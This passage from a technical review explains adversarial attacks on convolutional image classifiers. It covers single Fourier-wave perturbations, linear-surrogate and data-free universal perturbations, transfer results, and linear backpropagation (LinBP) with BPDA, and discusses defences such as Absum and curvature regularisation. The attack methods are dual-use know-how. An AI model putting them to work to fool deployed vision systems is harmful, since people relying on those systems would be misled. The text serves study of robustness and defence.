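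The groups grow with each such layer. VGG-16's five pooling layers reduce the grid from 224 by 224 to 7 by 7, which makes 49 groups of 1,024 frequencies each. Each group contains only 2% of all frequencies, but a pattern made from them can be much more complicated than a single wave. VGG-16's fully connected layers then mix all the groups, so the result describes the network's convolutional part and not the rows of U.

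For a network that ends by averaging over the whole grid, as ResNets do, the structure persists through to the logits. If the total stride is 32 and borders wrap around, shifting the image by 32 pixels does not change the surrogate's output, so each row of U repeats every 32 pixels.

Most networks pad the borders with zeros instead. How much this matters seems to depend on the layer. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024) reports that on random convolutions the wrap-around assumption can give a badly wrong largest singular value, especially with many channels or large filters. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) finds only a small error for the layers of ResNet-18. Both papers compare singular values, so they don't directly test whether the singular vectors still look like waves.

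The ReLUs are a bigger obstacle. For a real image, a channel's gates are open in some places and closed in others, so J(x) treats different parts of a wave differently and mixes frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation may not hold well in deep networks. They still expect waves to disturb the hidden layers, and rely on experiments to show it.

### The single Fourier attack

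Tsuzuku and Sato's attack adds one wave to the image, with the same strength in all three colours. To keep the pixel values real, it combines the complex wave with its conjugate, which gives cosine stripes. The attacker chooses only two whole numbers, the horizontal and vertical frequencies. They choose them by trying each pair on a small batch of images and counting how many predictions change. This requires the network's predicted labels, but not its weights, gradients or logits.

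On ImageNet, they used one frequency for all images and all four networks. They compared it with random noise and with the best of the precomputed perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for each network:

| Perturbation | Budget | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Single wave | 10 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
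| Sign of the wave | 10 | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
| Best precomputed perturbation | 10 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
| Random noise | 20 | 14.9% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| Single wave | 20 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |

At a budget of 10, the single wave fools the networks about four times as often as noise, but less often than the precomputed perturbations. Taking the sign of the wave turns smooth stripes into hard-edged ones that use the full budget at every pixel. The fundamental component of a square wave has 4/π (about 1.27) times the amplitude of a cosine of the same height, which may explain most of the improvement.

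On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10 and a frequency chosen for each network, fooling rates were 51% to 82%, compared with 5% to 8% for noise. On handwritten digits, the attack mostly failed, even with a budget of 30. Three of four networks changed their prediction on fewer than 1% of images.

A comparison with fully connected networks, which have no convolutions, supports the structural explanation. In most cases, Tsuzuku and Sato found no frequencies to which these networks were especially sensitive. Two convolutional designs, LeNet and DenseNet, resisted the attack better than the others. Tsuzuku and Sato attribute this to max-pooling, but VGG has max-pooling too, and the attack fooled it on 95.8% of images from CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes.

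### Which waves work

The structure explains why waves are natural candidates, but not why some frequencies work much better than others. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, use the same Fourier decomposition to study random convolutions with wrap-around borders. They prove that, with high probability, all the singular values of such a layer lie between two fixed constants if it has enough channels and sufficiently more input channels than output channels. Such a layer therefore does not stretch any frequency enormously more than the others.

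Daniely and Mehalel also use the upper constant to prove that, with a probability of at least 95%, one gradient step of roughly constant length changes the sign of a random convolutional network's output. Bubeck and colleagues had already shown this for fully connected networks. The proof covers smooth activations but not ReLUs. It also doesn't give a universal perturbation, because the gradient step depends on the image.

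The frequencies to which a trained network is most sensitive depend heavily on its training data. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured how much of the loss gradient falls into each frequency band. ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, while those trained on photographs of house numbers were most sensitive to low ones. The sensitivity of ImageNet networks generally peaked at middle frequencies, and adversarial training shifted the peak to low ones. A vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, so convolutions are not the only source of such preferences.

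### Absum, a defence against single waves

The Fourier result also suggests a defence: train the network so that its convolutions stretch no wave very much. One way is to compute each layer's singular values during training and cap them. Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019), in *Absum*, found that this spectral norm constraint works against the single Fourier attack, but it is slow. They propose a cheaper penalty for each filter, the absolute value of the sum of its weights:

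|Σ k(l, m)|.

After each training step, the method shifts all the weights of a filter by the same small amount to bring their sum closer to zero. A 3 by 3 filter whose weights sum to zero can still vary in eight independent ways. Weight decay and L1 regularisation, which penalise the size of every weight, would push the whole filter towards zero.

Kanai and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The table gives the accuracy on clean images, on images with the most damaging wave at a budget of 10, and under PGD perturbations transferred from a second copy of the network at a budget of 4:

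| Training | Clean | Worst wave | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 93.5% | 11.7% | 15.9% |
| Weight decay | 94.7% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| L1 regularisation | 93.4% | 15.6% | 15.7% |
| Absum | 89.7% | 53.9% | 26.3% |
| Spectral norm constraint | 88.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |

Absum ran about ten times as fast as the spectral norm constraint on images of this size, but protected the network less. On house numbers Absum gave more protection, with 73.7% accuracy under the worst wave compared with 62.9% for the constraint.

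It is not obvious why Absum works. The sum of a filter's weights is its response to a flat input, the wave of frequency zero. The edge filter from earlier has a sum of zero, so Absum would not penalise it, although it doubles the amplitude of the finest stripes. Kanai and colleagues justify the penalty by noting that the signals entering a convolution after a ReLU are never negative, but the changes a perturbation makes to those signals can be positive or negative.

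Absum doesn't protect against attackers who can compute the network's gradients. Against PGD with a budget of 4, a network trained with Absum had 0.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.17% without regularisation. Combined with adversarial training, Absum raised accuracy at a budget of 8 from 48.8% to 49.4%, about the same gain as from weight decay or L1 regularisation.

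## How well the surrogate's perturbations fool the original network

Gupta and colleagues tested their class-wise perturbations on seven networks in 2019. The smallest, which classifies MNIST's handwritten digits, has two convolutional and two fully connected layers and gets 99.3% of clean test images right. Their CIFAR-10 network has four convolutional and two fully connected layers and gets 83.6% right. The other five are pretrained ImageNet networks. The perturbations could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale for MNIST, 16 out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and 10 out of 255 for ImageNet, so the MNIST limit was almost eight times the ImageNet limit.

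On ImageNet, the perturbations fooled VGG-F on 51.7% of images, CaffeNet on 47.3%, VGG-16 on 46.0%, ResNet-18 on 43.6% and ResNet-50 on 33.8%. Random noise fools a network on 8 to 10% of images, less than a third of the lowest of these rates. At the same budget, the data-driven perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did much better, fooling VGG-F on 93.7% of images, CaffeNet on 93.3% and VGG-16 on 78.3%.

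### Where the attack loses its strength

To measure what each of the formula's two approximations costs, Gupta and colleagues started from an image-specific attack without either and added them one at a time:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| J(x), aiming at the nearest class | 97.5% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| J(x), aiming at the average class | 81.5% | 83.9% | 96.2% |
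| U, aiming at the average class | 87.5% | 51.8% | 46.0% |

Aiming at the average lowers the fooling rate by 16 percentage points on MNIST, 14 on CIFAR-10 and only 3 for VGG-16 on ImageNet. The number of classes may explain the small drop on ImageNet. With 999 other classes, at least one probably has a logit close to the predicted class's, so lowering the predicted class's logit is often enough to change the prediction.

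Replacing J(x) with U then causes a drop of 32 points on CIFAR-10 and 50 on VGG-16. The CIFAR-10 network already used average pooling, so its whole drop comes from deleting the activations. On VGG-16, the switch to U both deletes the ReLUs and replaces max-pooling, and we can't tell from the figures how much of the 50-point drop each change causes. One could find out by computing the Jacobian at each image for two versions of the network, one with only the ReLUs deleted and one with only the max-pooling replaced.

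On MNIST, the switch to U raised the fooling rate by 6 points. Gupta and colleagues list no pooling layers for this network, so the gain also comes from deleting the activations. They don't explain the gain. In the toy network, the surrogate's step also did more damage than the gradient step at large budgets, because it opened a closed gate. The same may have happened on MNIST, where the budget of 0.3 is almost a third of the full pixel range. If so, the surrogate should lose its lead at smaller budgets.

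The results get worse with depth across the three networks, which have three, five and fifteen ReLU layers. The calculation for random networks predicts this, but the networks also differ in dataset, budget and number of classes, and three cases are too few to separate these influences. The fooling rates also don't show how much weaker U's direction is than the gradient's. On VGG-16, the attack with J(x) already has a fooling rate close to 100%, and a smaller budget may have been enough to reach it. Comparing the two directions would require finding the budget at which each reaches the same fooling rate, but the ablation uses only one budget per dataset.

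### Perturbations tried on other networks

Gupta and colleagues also tried each ImageNet network's perturbations on the other four. Each row is a source and each column a victim:

| Source | VGG-F | CaffeNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 51.7% | 36.5% | 22.4% | 15.6% | 25.2% |
| CaffeNet | 40.6% | 47.3% | 36.8% | 25.8% | 39.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 49.4% | 41.3% | 43.6% | 33.3% | 46.9% |
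| ResNet-50 | 46.3% | 40.8% | 41.1% | 33.8% | 48.1% |
| VGG-16 | 44.7% | 42.7% | 36.1% | 23.6% | 46.0% |

Perturbations from ResNet-50's surrogate fool ResNet-50 itself the least, at 33.8%, and VGG-16 the most, at 48.1%. No other source fools ResNet-50 more often than its own surrogate does, and VGG-F's perturbations fool it on only 15.6% of images, less than twice the rate of noise. ResNet-50 is the hardest of the five networks to fool with perturbations of this kind, so its low rate is weak evidence that its surrogate is unusually inaccurate, and the higher rate on VGG-16 doesn't mean that the surrogate describes VGG-16 better.

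This resistance may not extend to other universal perturbations. The data-driven perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled the even deeper ResNet-152 on 84.0% of images, a higher rate than on VGG-16. Linear surrogates in general may therefore miss directions to which ResNets are sensitive.

Depth alone doesn't explain the table either. The fooling rates on the diagonal fall as the networks get deeper, from VGG-F and CaffeNet with eight layers of weights to ResNet-50 with fifty. But perturbations from the two ResNets fool the other networks most often, on an average of 43% and 44% of images, and those from VGG-F least often, at 25%. This wouldn't be expected if the rates on the diagonal fell because deeper networks had worse surrogates. Skip connections and batch normalisation may help the ResNets' perturbations transfer, since both made the gradients at different inputs more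 alike in random networks.

Knowing the victim's own weights helps little. On average, a network's own surrogate beats the best of the other four by 1.6 percentage points, and on VGG-16 both ResNet surrogates beat VGG-16's own. In the corresponding table by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the average advantage is 15.6 points, even though two of the six networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, are nearly identical in design. Perhaps the surrogate keeps mostly what different networks have in common and loses what is specific to each. VGG-F is an exception, since its surrogate's perturbations work about twice as well on VGG-F as on the other networks.

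Three networks appear in both tables, which allows a direct comparison at the same budget:

| Source and victim | Linear surrogate | Data-driven |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F to CaffeNet | 36.5% | 71.8% |
| CaffeNet to VGG-F | 40.6% | 74.0% |
| VGG-F to VGG-16 | 25.2% | 42.1% |
| CaffeNet to VGG-16 | 39.4% | 39.9% |
| VGG-16 to VGG-F | 44.7% | 63.4% |
| VGG-16 to CaffeNet | 42.7% | 55.8% |

The surrogate comes close only from CaffeNet to VGG-16.

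### Easy and difficult classes

The fooling rate on VGG-16 averages 46.0% but varies widely between classes. Gupta and colleagues found 77 of the 1,000 classes with a rate below 20% and 37 with a rate above 80%. The validation set has 50 images per class, so chance alone would typically shift a class's measured rate by about 7 percentage points, far too little to produce such a spread. An attacker who wants to suppress a particular class therefore can't rely on the average.

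The same classes tend to be vulnerable in different networks. A class's fooling rates on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 differ by an average of 10.96 points, and up to about 8 points of that could come from the small number of images. Gupta and colleagues conclude that some ImageNet classes are inherently harder to misclassify with universal perturbations. However, both networks learned from the same photographs, so the training set could be the cause. It is also unclear how much of the pattern is specific to the surrogate, because images from a class that closely resembles another may be easily misclassified under any disturbance. Per-class fooling rates under random noise would help settle this, but the paper gives only the overall range.

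### Directions that images share

One perturbation can fool a network on many images only if the damaging directions at those images have something in common. Gupta and colleagues looked for common directions on MNIST by computing an FGSM perturbation for each image, putting these side by side in a matrix and calculating its singular vectors. The singular values fell quickly, so a few directions account for most of the perturbations. Random combinations of the first five singular vectors, within the budget, fooled the network on an average of 36% of images from a separate part of the test set.

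The surrogate's perturbation for the digit 0 had a high cosine similarity with the first few of these vectors. So although U was built without any images, it gives a direction close to those FGSM finds from the images. This also helps explain the high fooling rate on MNIST.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found something similar on CaffeNet. They computed singular vectors from the smallest adversarial perturbation for each image, and a random combination of the first 100 fooled nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length. They also estimated that if the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, a universal perturbation would have to be at least ten times as long as the one they found. This shared structure is probably a large part of why the surrogate of a trained VGG-16 works as well as it does, and the calculation for random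 networks with independent gates leaves it out.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports a result that seems to contradict this. In an ordinary MNIST network, the loss gradients at random pairs of images are uncorrelated. But this can happen even in a linear classifier. For example, the gradient at every image of class j could be ū − uⱼ, where uⱼ is the weight vector of class j and ū is the mean of the ten weight vectors. These gradients sum to zero over the ten classes, so if the classes are equally common, the dot products of random pairs average zero. Images of the same digit would still have identical gradients, but only about one random pair in ten shows the same digit.

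### The boundaries after adversarial training

In the hyperplane fits to MNIST boundaries described earlier, 38 of 81 had a predicted R² of at least 0.9 on the ordinary network, and none did after adversarial training. Gupta and colleagues infer that the boundaries are no longer linear, but they made the adversarial images with FGSM, so all the boundary points lie in directions that FGSM favours, and the boundaries could be more curved elsewhere. It is also unclear which boundaries they counted, since ten digits form 45 pairs, or 90 if the order matters.

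Part of the fall after adversarial training could also come from the method. A hyperplane for 784-pixel images has 785 coefficients, so a reliable fit needs many points. These points come from successful attacks, and an adversarially trained network yields fewer of them. The paper doesn't give the number of points.

On the adversarially trained network, the singular values fell more slowly, which suggests that images share fewer vulnerable directions. Random combinations of the first five singular vectors fooled this network on only 1.7% of images. That result is harder to interpret, because adversarial training makes a network resist perturbations in every direction, including any that images still share.

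Around each single image, however, adversarial training can make a network more linear, as the measurements of Qin and colleagues showed. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, took ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers and trained them further on adversarial images. They then measured the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its gradient changes, around 100 test images. It fell sharply. This also changed how well simple attacks work compared with stronger ones. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4 out of 255:

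| Network | One FGSM step | 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial training | 61.0% | 56.9% |

Recomputing the gradient helps an attacker a great deal against the original network, but after adversarial training, the gradient at the starting image works almost as well as twenty recomputed ones.

Low curvature also makes a network more robust if nothing else changes. Suppose the loss has to rise by 1 to change the label, and its slope at the image is 1. If the slope stays constant, the attacker needs a step of length 1. If the slope increases by 4 for every unit of distance, a step of 0.5 is enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the effect directly by penalising curvature during training, without adversarial images. At a budget of 8, a ResNet-18 trained this way was 36.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 0% after ordinary training and 43.7%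 after adversarial training. This is consistent with Goodfellow's argument that linearity makes networks vulnerable, which depends on the size of the slope.

Near-linearity around each image is compatible with the failed hyperplane fits, because the slope can still differ from one image to another. One adversarially trained MNIST network illustrates how both can hold. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports that this network uses only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of these filters reads one pixel at a time and outputs nothing until the pixel's brightness passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the perturbation budget is 0.3. A black background pixel (value 0) can rise only to 0.3, and a white pixel in the digit (value 1) can fall only to 0.7. Neither crosses the threshold, so the gates stay fixed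 and the first layer is exactly linear within the budget, apart from grey pixels at the edges of strokes.

Another image of the same digit has its strokes in slightly different places, so different gates are open and the scores depend on different pixels. The network can therefore be almost linear around each image while no single hyperplane fits the whole boundary, and a linear surrogate would be a poor guide to such a network. Deleting the ReLUs also removes the thresholds, so U gives weight to background pixels too, and the attacker wastes part of the perturbation budget on changes that the first layer blocks. The thresholds are not enough to make a network robust, though. When the same researchers built these features into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test image.

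Adversarially trained networks may still have vulnerabilities in common with one another. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 ImageNet networks this way and tested image-specific perturbations on a selection of them, with a budget of 16. The table shows the average accuracy of the victims, so lower figures mean better transfer:

| Source | Adversarially trained victims | Ordinary victims |
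|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

The same changes to a given image therefore seem to be damaging across adversarially trained networks. Gupta and colleagues looked instead for changes that are damaging across different images on the same network.

### Data-free universal perturbations in 2025 and 2026

The rates of 34 to 52% date from 2019, and newer data-free methods do far better at the same budget of 10 out of 255. One of the strongest is by Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*. It fools VGG-16 on 96.3% of images and ResNet-50 on 77.6%, compared with 46.0% and 33.8% for the linear surrogate. The attacker doesn't need to know the image's class either. The table compares it with Fast Feature Fool, the method of Yan and Tian, and SGA-UAP, a 2023 method that uses training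 images:

| Method | Training images | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool | No | 47.1% | not reported | 56.4% |
| Yan and Tian | No | 93.4% | 65.5% | 60.4% |
| Lee and colleagues | No | 96.3% | 85.7% | 81.4% |
| SGA-UAP | Yes | 98.4% | 94.0% | 92.1% |

Training images still help on the source network, but the method of Lee and colleagues often transfers better. Their perturbation for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on 74.1% of images, compared with 49.0% for SGA-UAP.

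Like Fast Feature Fool, this method looks for a perturbation that makes the convolutional layers respond as strongly as possible. It improves on Fast Feature Fool by making substitute images from the perturbation itself. Lee and colleagues noticed that a network assigns different classes to different parts of a universal perturbation. In one example, it classified the whole perturbation as a safe, but smaller sections as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine. They therefore add random noise to the current perturbation, cut out random sections and enlarge them to use as training images. They also rotate, rescale or shuffle these images, and give more weight to those that the perturbation disturbs least.

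The search takes up to 10,000 iterations, whereas the surrogate needs one backward pass per class. Despite its name, the search also depends partly on data, because Lee and colleagues chose its settings using ImageNet training images.

Yan and Tian's method resembles the surrogate more closely, since it also follows the perturbation through the linear layers without any gates. For each layer, they compute the direction that the layer stretches most, then search for a perturbation that lines up with this direction at every layer. Their method fools VGG-16 about twice as often as the surrogate does, which suggests that ignoring the gates does not by itself limit an attack to 46%. The surrogate's perturbation has to move the logits in a particular direction, which depends on how the signs of many paths combine. A perturbation that only has to cause a large disturbance can succeed even if the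 gates change where the disturbance ends up.

Yan and Tian justify ignoring the nonlinear layers by noting that ReLUs and max-pooling never enlarge the difference between two signals. A network can therefore amplify a perturbation by no more than the product of its linear layers' largest singular values, though the actual amplification can be much smaller. The fooling rate depends on where the search starts. On VGG-16, it was 80.4% from uniform noise, 86.0% from Gaussian noise, and 93.4% from values based on the average colours of ImageNet.

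Unlike the linear surrogate, this attack doesn't need every layer of the source network. With the first half of the parameters, it fooled AlexNet on 90.0% of images, 4 points less than with all of them. Yan and Tian highlight this small loss, but the same restriction cut the fooling rate on VGG-16 by 26 points, to 67.1%. With three quarters of the parameters, the rate on VGG-16 was 91.5%.

By 2026, researchers were also using data-free universal perturbations for protection. *LymphNode* (2026) describes a way to lock a neural network against unauthorised use with a perturbation that saturates its internal signals. It uses a successor of Fast Feature Fool because the perturbation only has to disable one known network and doesn't need to transfer. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) describes a perturbation that protects pictures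 from alteration by image generators. Its data-free version learns from random jigsaw patterns with blurred edges, which become more complex during training.

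## Linearising only the backward pass

On VGG-16, replacing each image's own Jacobian with U lowered the fooling rate of Gupta and colleagues' attack by 50 percentage points. An attacker can linearise less than that by deleting only some of the ReLUs, or by leaving the network intact and ignoring ReLUs only when computing the gradient. Guo, Li and Chen (2020) tried both in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They wanted perturbations that transfer to other networks, and cared about fidelity to the source network only as far as it helped with this.

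### Removing the ReLUs from the last two blocks

Guo and colleagues' first source network was a VGG-19 with batch normalisation that classifies 93.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They deleted the ReLUs in the last two of its five convolutional blocks and kept the rest. The gradient of this partly linear network still varies from image to image, because each image activates a different set of ReLUs in the first three blocks. They treat the ReLUs as the only nonlinearity and don't mention VGG's max-pooling, which they apparently left in place.

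They computed perturbations with a budget of 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The victims were the original VGG-19 and three networks of other designs, and the 5,000 test images were ones that all the victims classified correctly. The table shows the share of images on which the attack succeeded:

| Attack and source | VGG-19 | Wide ResNet | ResNeXt | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
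| FGSM, original network | 66.7% | 39.5% | 42.4% | 39.9% |
| FGSM, partly linear | 45.0% | 28.7% | 31.0% | 27.4% |
| FGSM, partly linear and fine-tuned | 82.3% | 55.4% | 57.6% | 55.5% |
| I-FGSM, original network | 99.96% | 64.3% | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| I-FGSM, partly linear | 90.9% | 76.7% | 77.4% | 75.0% |
| I-FGSM, partly linear and fine-tuned | 99.7% | 91.4% | 92.6% | 90.4% |

Deleting the ReLUs without retraining made single-step FGSM less effective on every victim. I-FGSM also became less effective on VGG-19, but gained 12 to 13 points on the other three networks. So, at least for the iterative attack, the partly linear network produces perturbations that transfer better, even though it approximates VGG-19 less well.

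### Fine-tuning, and fine-tuning for too long

Deleting ReLUs from a trained network damages its predictions, so Guo and colleagues trained the partly linear network further and repeated the attacks as training went on. From the first epoch (one pass through the training images), perturbations crafted on this network transferred better than those from the original VGG-19. I-FGSM perturbations transferred best around epoch 80, just after a scheduled cut in the learning rate. Transfer then declined, which they attribute to overfitting. The fine-tuned rows in the table use the best epoch for each attack, which a real attacker would not know in advance.

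They also trained the partly linear design from scratch. Its adversarial examples eventually transferred about as well as those from the fully fine-tuned version, and both sets transferred better than the original network's. Examples from the fine-tuned network still fooled VGG-19 easily, but for examples from the network trained from scratch, VGG-19 was as hard to fool as any other victim. Inheriting VGG-19's weights therefore helps in attacking VGG-19, but isn't needed for the improved transfer to other designs.

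In another variant, they froze the first three blocks and trained only the linear ones. Apart from pooling, this amounts to fitting a linear classifier to fixed features. Transfer again improved at first, but then declined for longer and ended below the original VGG-19's.

Guo and colleagues conclude that deleting ReLUs involves a trade-off. Perturbations from a more linear source can transfer better, but if the source predicts poorly, its gradients no longer resemble those of the victims. The gain from early fine-tuning fits this explanation. The trade-off may also explain why linearising all the way to U works less well, since U has lost far more of the original network's computation and is not retrained.

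### A real forward pass and a linear backward pass

To avoid the trade-off, Guo and colleagues delete the ReLUs only where they affect the gradient. Take a network with three linear layers and gate matrices D₁ and D₂, as before. Let q be the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits (the class probabilities, minus 1 for the true class). Written as a row vector, the true loss gradient is

qᵀW₃D₂W₂D₁W₁.

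Linear backpropagation, or LinBP, runs the network normally to get q and the gates, then leaves out the gates of the later layers:

qᵀW₃W₂D₁W₁.

The attacker uses the gradient from the linearised backward pass in place of the true gradient in FGSM, I-FGSM or any other gradient-based attack. The network needs no fine-tuning, because the predictions still come from the original forward pass.

The partly linear network gives almost the same expression at the same image. Its early gates D₁ are identical. Apart from possible differences in the winners of the later max-pooling layers, only q differs, because it comes from the damaged network's own predictions. The single-step results are therefore a clean test of the diagnosis. FGSM fooled the wide ResNet on 28.7% of images with the damaged network's q and on 55.6% with the real network's q.

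A small example shows why q matters. Suppose the predicted class has the row (0, 0) and the other classes, B and C, have the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). If the original network gives B a probability of 30% and C a probability of 1%, the gradient is 0.3·(2, −1) + 0.01·(−1, 2) = (0.59, −0.28). The attacker raises the first input and lowers the second, which favours B. If deleting the ReLUs swapped the two probabilities, the attacker would do the opposite and push the image away from B, the most likely wrong label.

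If LinBP drops every gate, the gradient becomes qᵀU, apart from the effect of max-pooling. The attack then uses one fixed matrix, U, but still pushes each image toward the rival classes to which the original network assigns high probability. This is close to a combination that Gupta and colleagues did not test, since they always paired U with the average class.

On CIFAR-10, LinBP matched the partly linear network at its best epoch. With I-FGSM, it fooled the wide ResNet on 91.6% of images, ResNeXt on 92.1% and DenseNet on 89.9%. A single LinBP step also fooled VGG-19 itself on 92.5% of images, compared with 66.7% for a step along the true gradient. The true gradient is the best direction for a tiny step but not necessarily for one that uses the whole perturbation budget, as in the toy network, where a closed gate opened partway through the step.

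### Rescaling the residual branches

In a network with skip connections, ignoring the gates gives the residual branches too much weight, as the analysis of the full surrogate showed. A residual block that computes z + W₂·ReLU(W₁z) has the derivative

I + W₂DW₁,

and dropping D usually enlarges the second term but leaves I unchanged. An earlier method, the skip gradient method (SGM), had improved transfer by doing the reverse and shrinking the gradient through the residual branches. Guo and colleagues therefore multiply the ungated branch by a factor α,

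I + αW₂W₁, with α = ‖W₂DW₁‖ / ‖W₂W₁‖,

so that it has the same size as it would with its gates. The attack computes α separately for each block, and if all the gates in a block are open, α is 1.

Suppose the toy network's score h₁ − 2h₂ is the residual branch that a block adds to its first input. With the gate of h₂ closed, the branch's true derivative is (1, 1), and the skip connection adds (1, 0), for a total of (2, 1). Without gates, the branch contributes (−1, 3) and the total is (0, 3), so the first input no longer seems to matter. Since α is √2/√10, or 0.45, the rescaled branch is (−0.45, 1.34) and the total is (0.55, 1.34), which has the correct signs.

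Scaling the branch by α matches its size but does not necessarily give the best fit. If half the gates are open at random, α is about 0.71, while the best average slope is ½, as in the earlier calculation for a single ReLU. Shrinking the branch further might therefore help. Guo and colleagues combined LinBP with SGM, which multiplies the branch by another fixed factor. With ResNet-50 as the source model and a budget of 0.03, a factor of 0.5 raised average transfer from 46.2% to 52.0%.

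Rescaling makes a large difference. When one of the paper's reviewers asked for a test without it, the authors replied that average transfer from ResNet-50 at a budget of 0.1 fell from 96.9% to 81.4%.

### The straight-through estimator and BPDA

Running one function forwards and differentiating another began as a way to train networks that have no useful gradient. A unit that outputs 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary backpropagation passes no gradient through it. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits Geoffrey Hinton, in a 2012 lecture, with the idea of backpropagating as if the unit were the identity function. The paper calls this the straight-through estimator and notes that the estimate is biased and that its sign is guaranteed to be right only for a single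 layer of such units.

LinBP makes the same substitution, although a ReLU, unlike a threshold, has a perfectly usable derivative. (The name can be confusing. As *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes, some researchers reserve it for a more careful estimator for units that fire at random.)

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) brought the idea to adversarial attacks. Some defences clean up each image with a step that has no useful derivative, which stops gradient-based attacks without making the classifier more robust. Because the cleaned image resembles the original, the attacker can run the step normally in the forward pass and treat it as the identity in the backward pass. The general method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), replaces any layer that lacks a useful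 derivative with a similar differentiable function, but only in the backward pass. Replacing the layer in both passes was either many times less effective or didn't work at all. Similarly, the partly linear VGG-19 without fine-tuning was less effective than LinBP.

Athalye and colleagues add in a footnote that BPDA can also give a more useful gradient for a network that is already differentiable, and LinBP uses it this way. However, they rely on the substitute being close to the layer it replaces. The identity function is close to a cleaning step that barely alters the image, but it matches a ReLU only on positive inputs.

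*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) points out that LinBP's forward and backward passes correspond to two different functions. A small step along the LinBP gradient is therefore not guaranteed to raise the loss, and may lower it. For example, the score ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) has a true slope of 1 at x = 1, but LinBP gives 1 − 2 = −1. An attacker using LinBP to raise the score would move left, and the score would fall until x passed 0.

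Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, analysed the same problem in training, using a network with two linear layers, threshold units and normally distributed inputs. Substituting the derivative of a ReLU for that of the threshold gives, on average, a direction that reduces the loss, and training converges. With the derivative of the identity, training can become unstable near certain local minima, because the substitute gradient need not vanish there. These results concern weights and threshold units, so they don't transfer directly to attacks on ReLU networks, but they are a reason not to assume that the identity is a safe substitute.

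### Transfer from ResNet-50 on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the source and five other designs as victims: Inception v3, DenseNet, MobileNet v2, PNASNet and SENet. They compared LinBP with SGM and with two methods that target hidden layers. One, TAP, maximises the disturbance in several hidden layers at once. The other, ILA, starts from a finished perturbation and pushes one hidden layer further in the direction in which the perturbation has already moved it. I-FGSM, SGM, TAP and LinBP each ran for 300 steps, and ILA ran for 100 steps on the finished I-FGSM perturbations. The table gives the average success on the five victims:

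| Method | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.2% | 38.6% | 63.1% |
| SGM | 32.0% | 52.1% | 81.4% |
| TAP | 33.8% | 64.1% | 94.1% |
| ILA | 41.0% | 67.8% | 93.2% |
| LinBP | 46.2% | 75.5% | 96.9% |

At a budget of 0.03, LinBP doubled the success rate of plain I-FGSM, though its rate varied from 30.0% on PNASNet to 64.2% on MobileNet v2. All five methods fooled ResNet-50 itself on every image. Combining LinBP with ILA and SGM raised the average to 57.6%, so the methods are at least partly complementary.

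LinBP helped only slightly with a single step. At the same budget, FGSM averaged 28.6% with LinBP and 26.2% without it. Plain FGSM transferred better here than 300 steps of plain I-FGSM, so much of LinBP's benefit on ImageNet comes from making the extra steps useful for transfer.

### Where linearisation starts

LinBP has one main setting, the layer from which it starts ignoring gates. Guo and colleagues used the same layer at which they applied ILA, so LinBP ignored gates in the last two blocks of VGG-19 and the last eight of ResNet-50's sixteen residual blocks. When they varied the starting layer on both networks, transfer changed noticeably. At the best layers, LinBP did as well as ILA or better.

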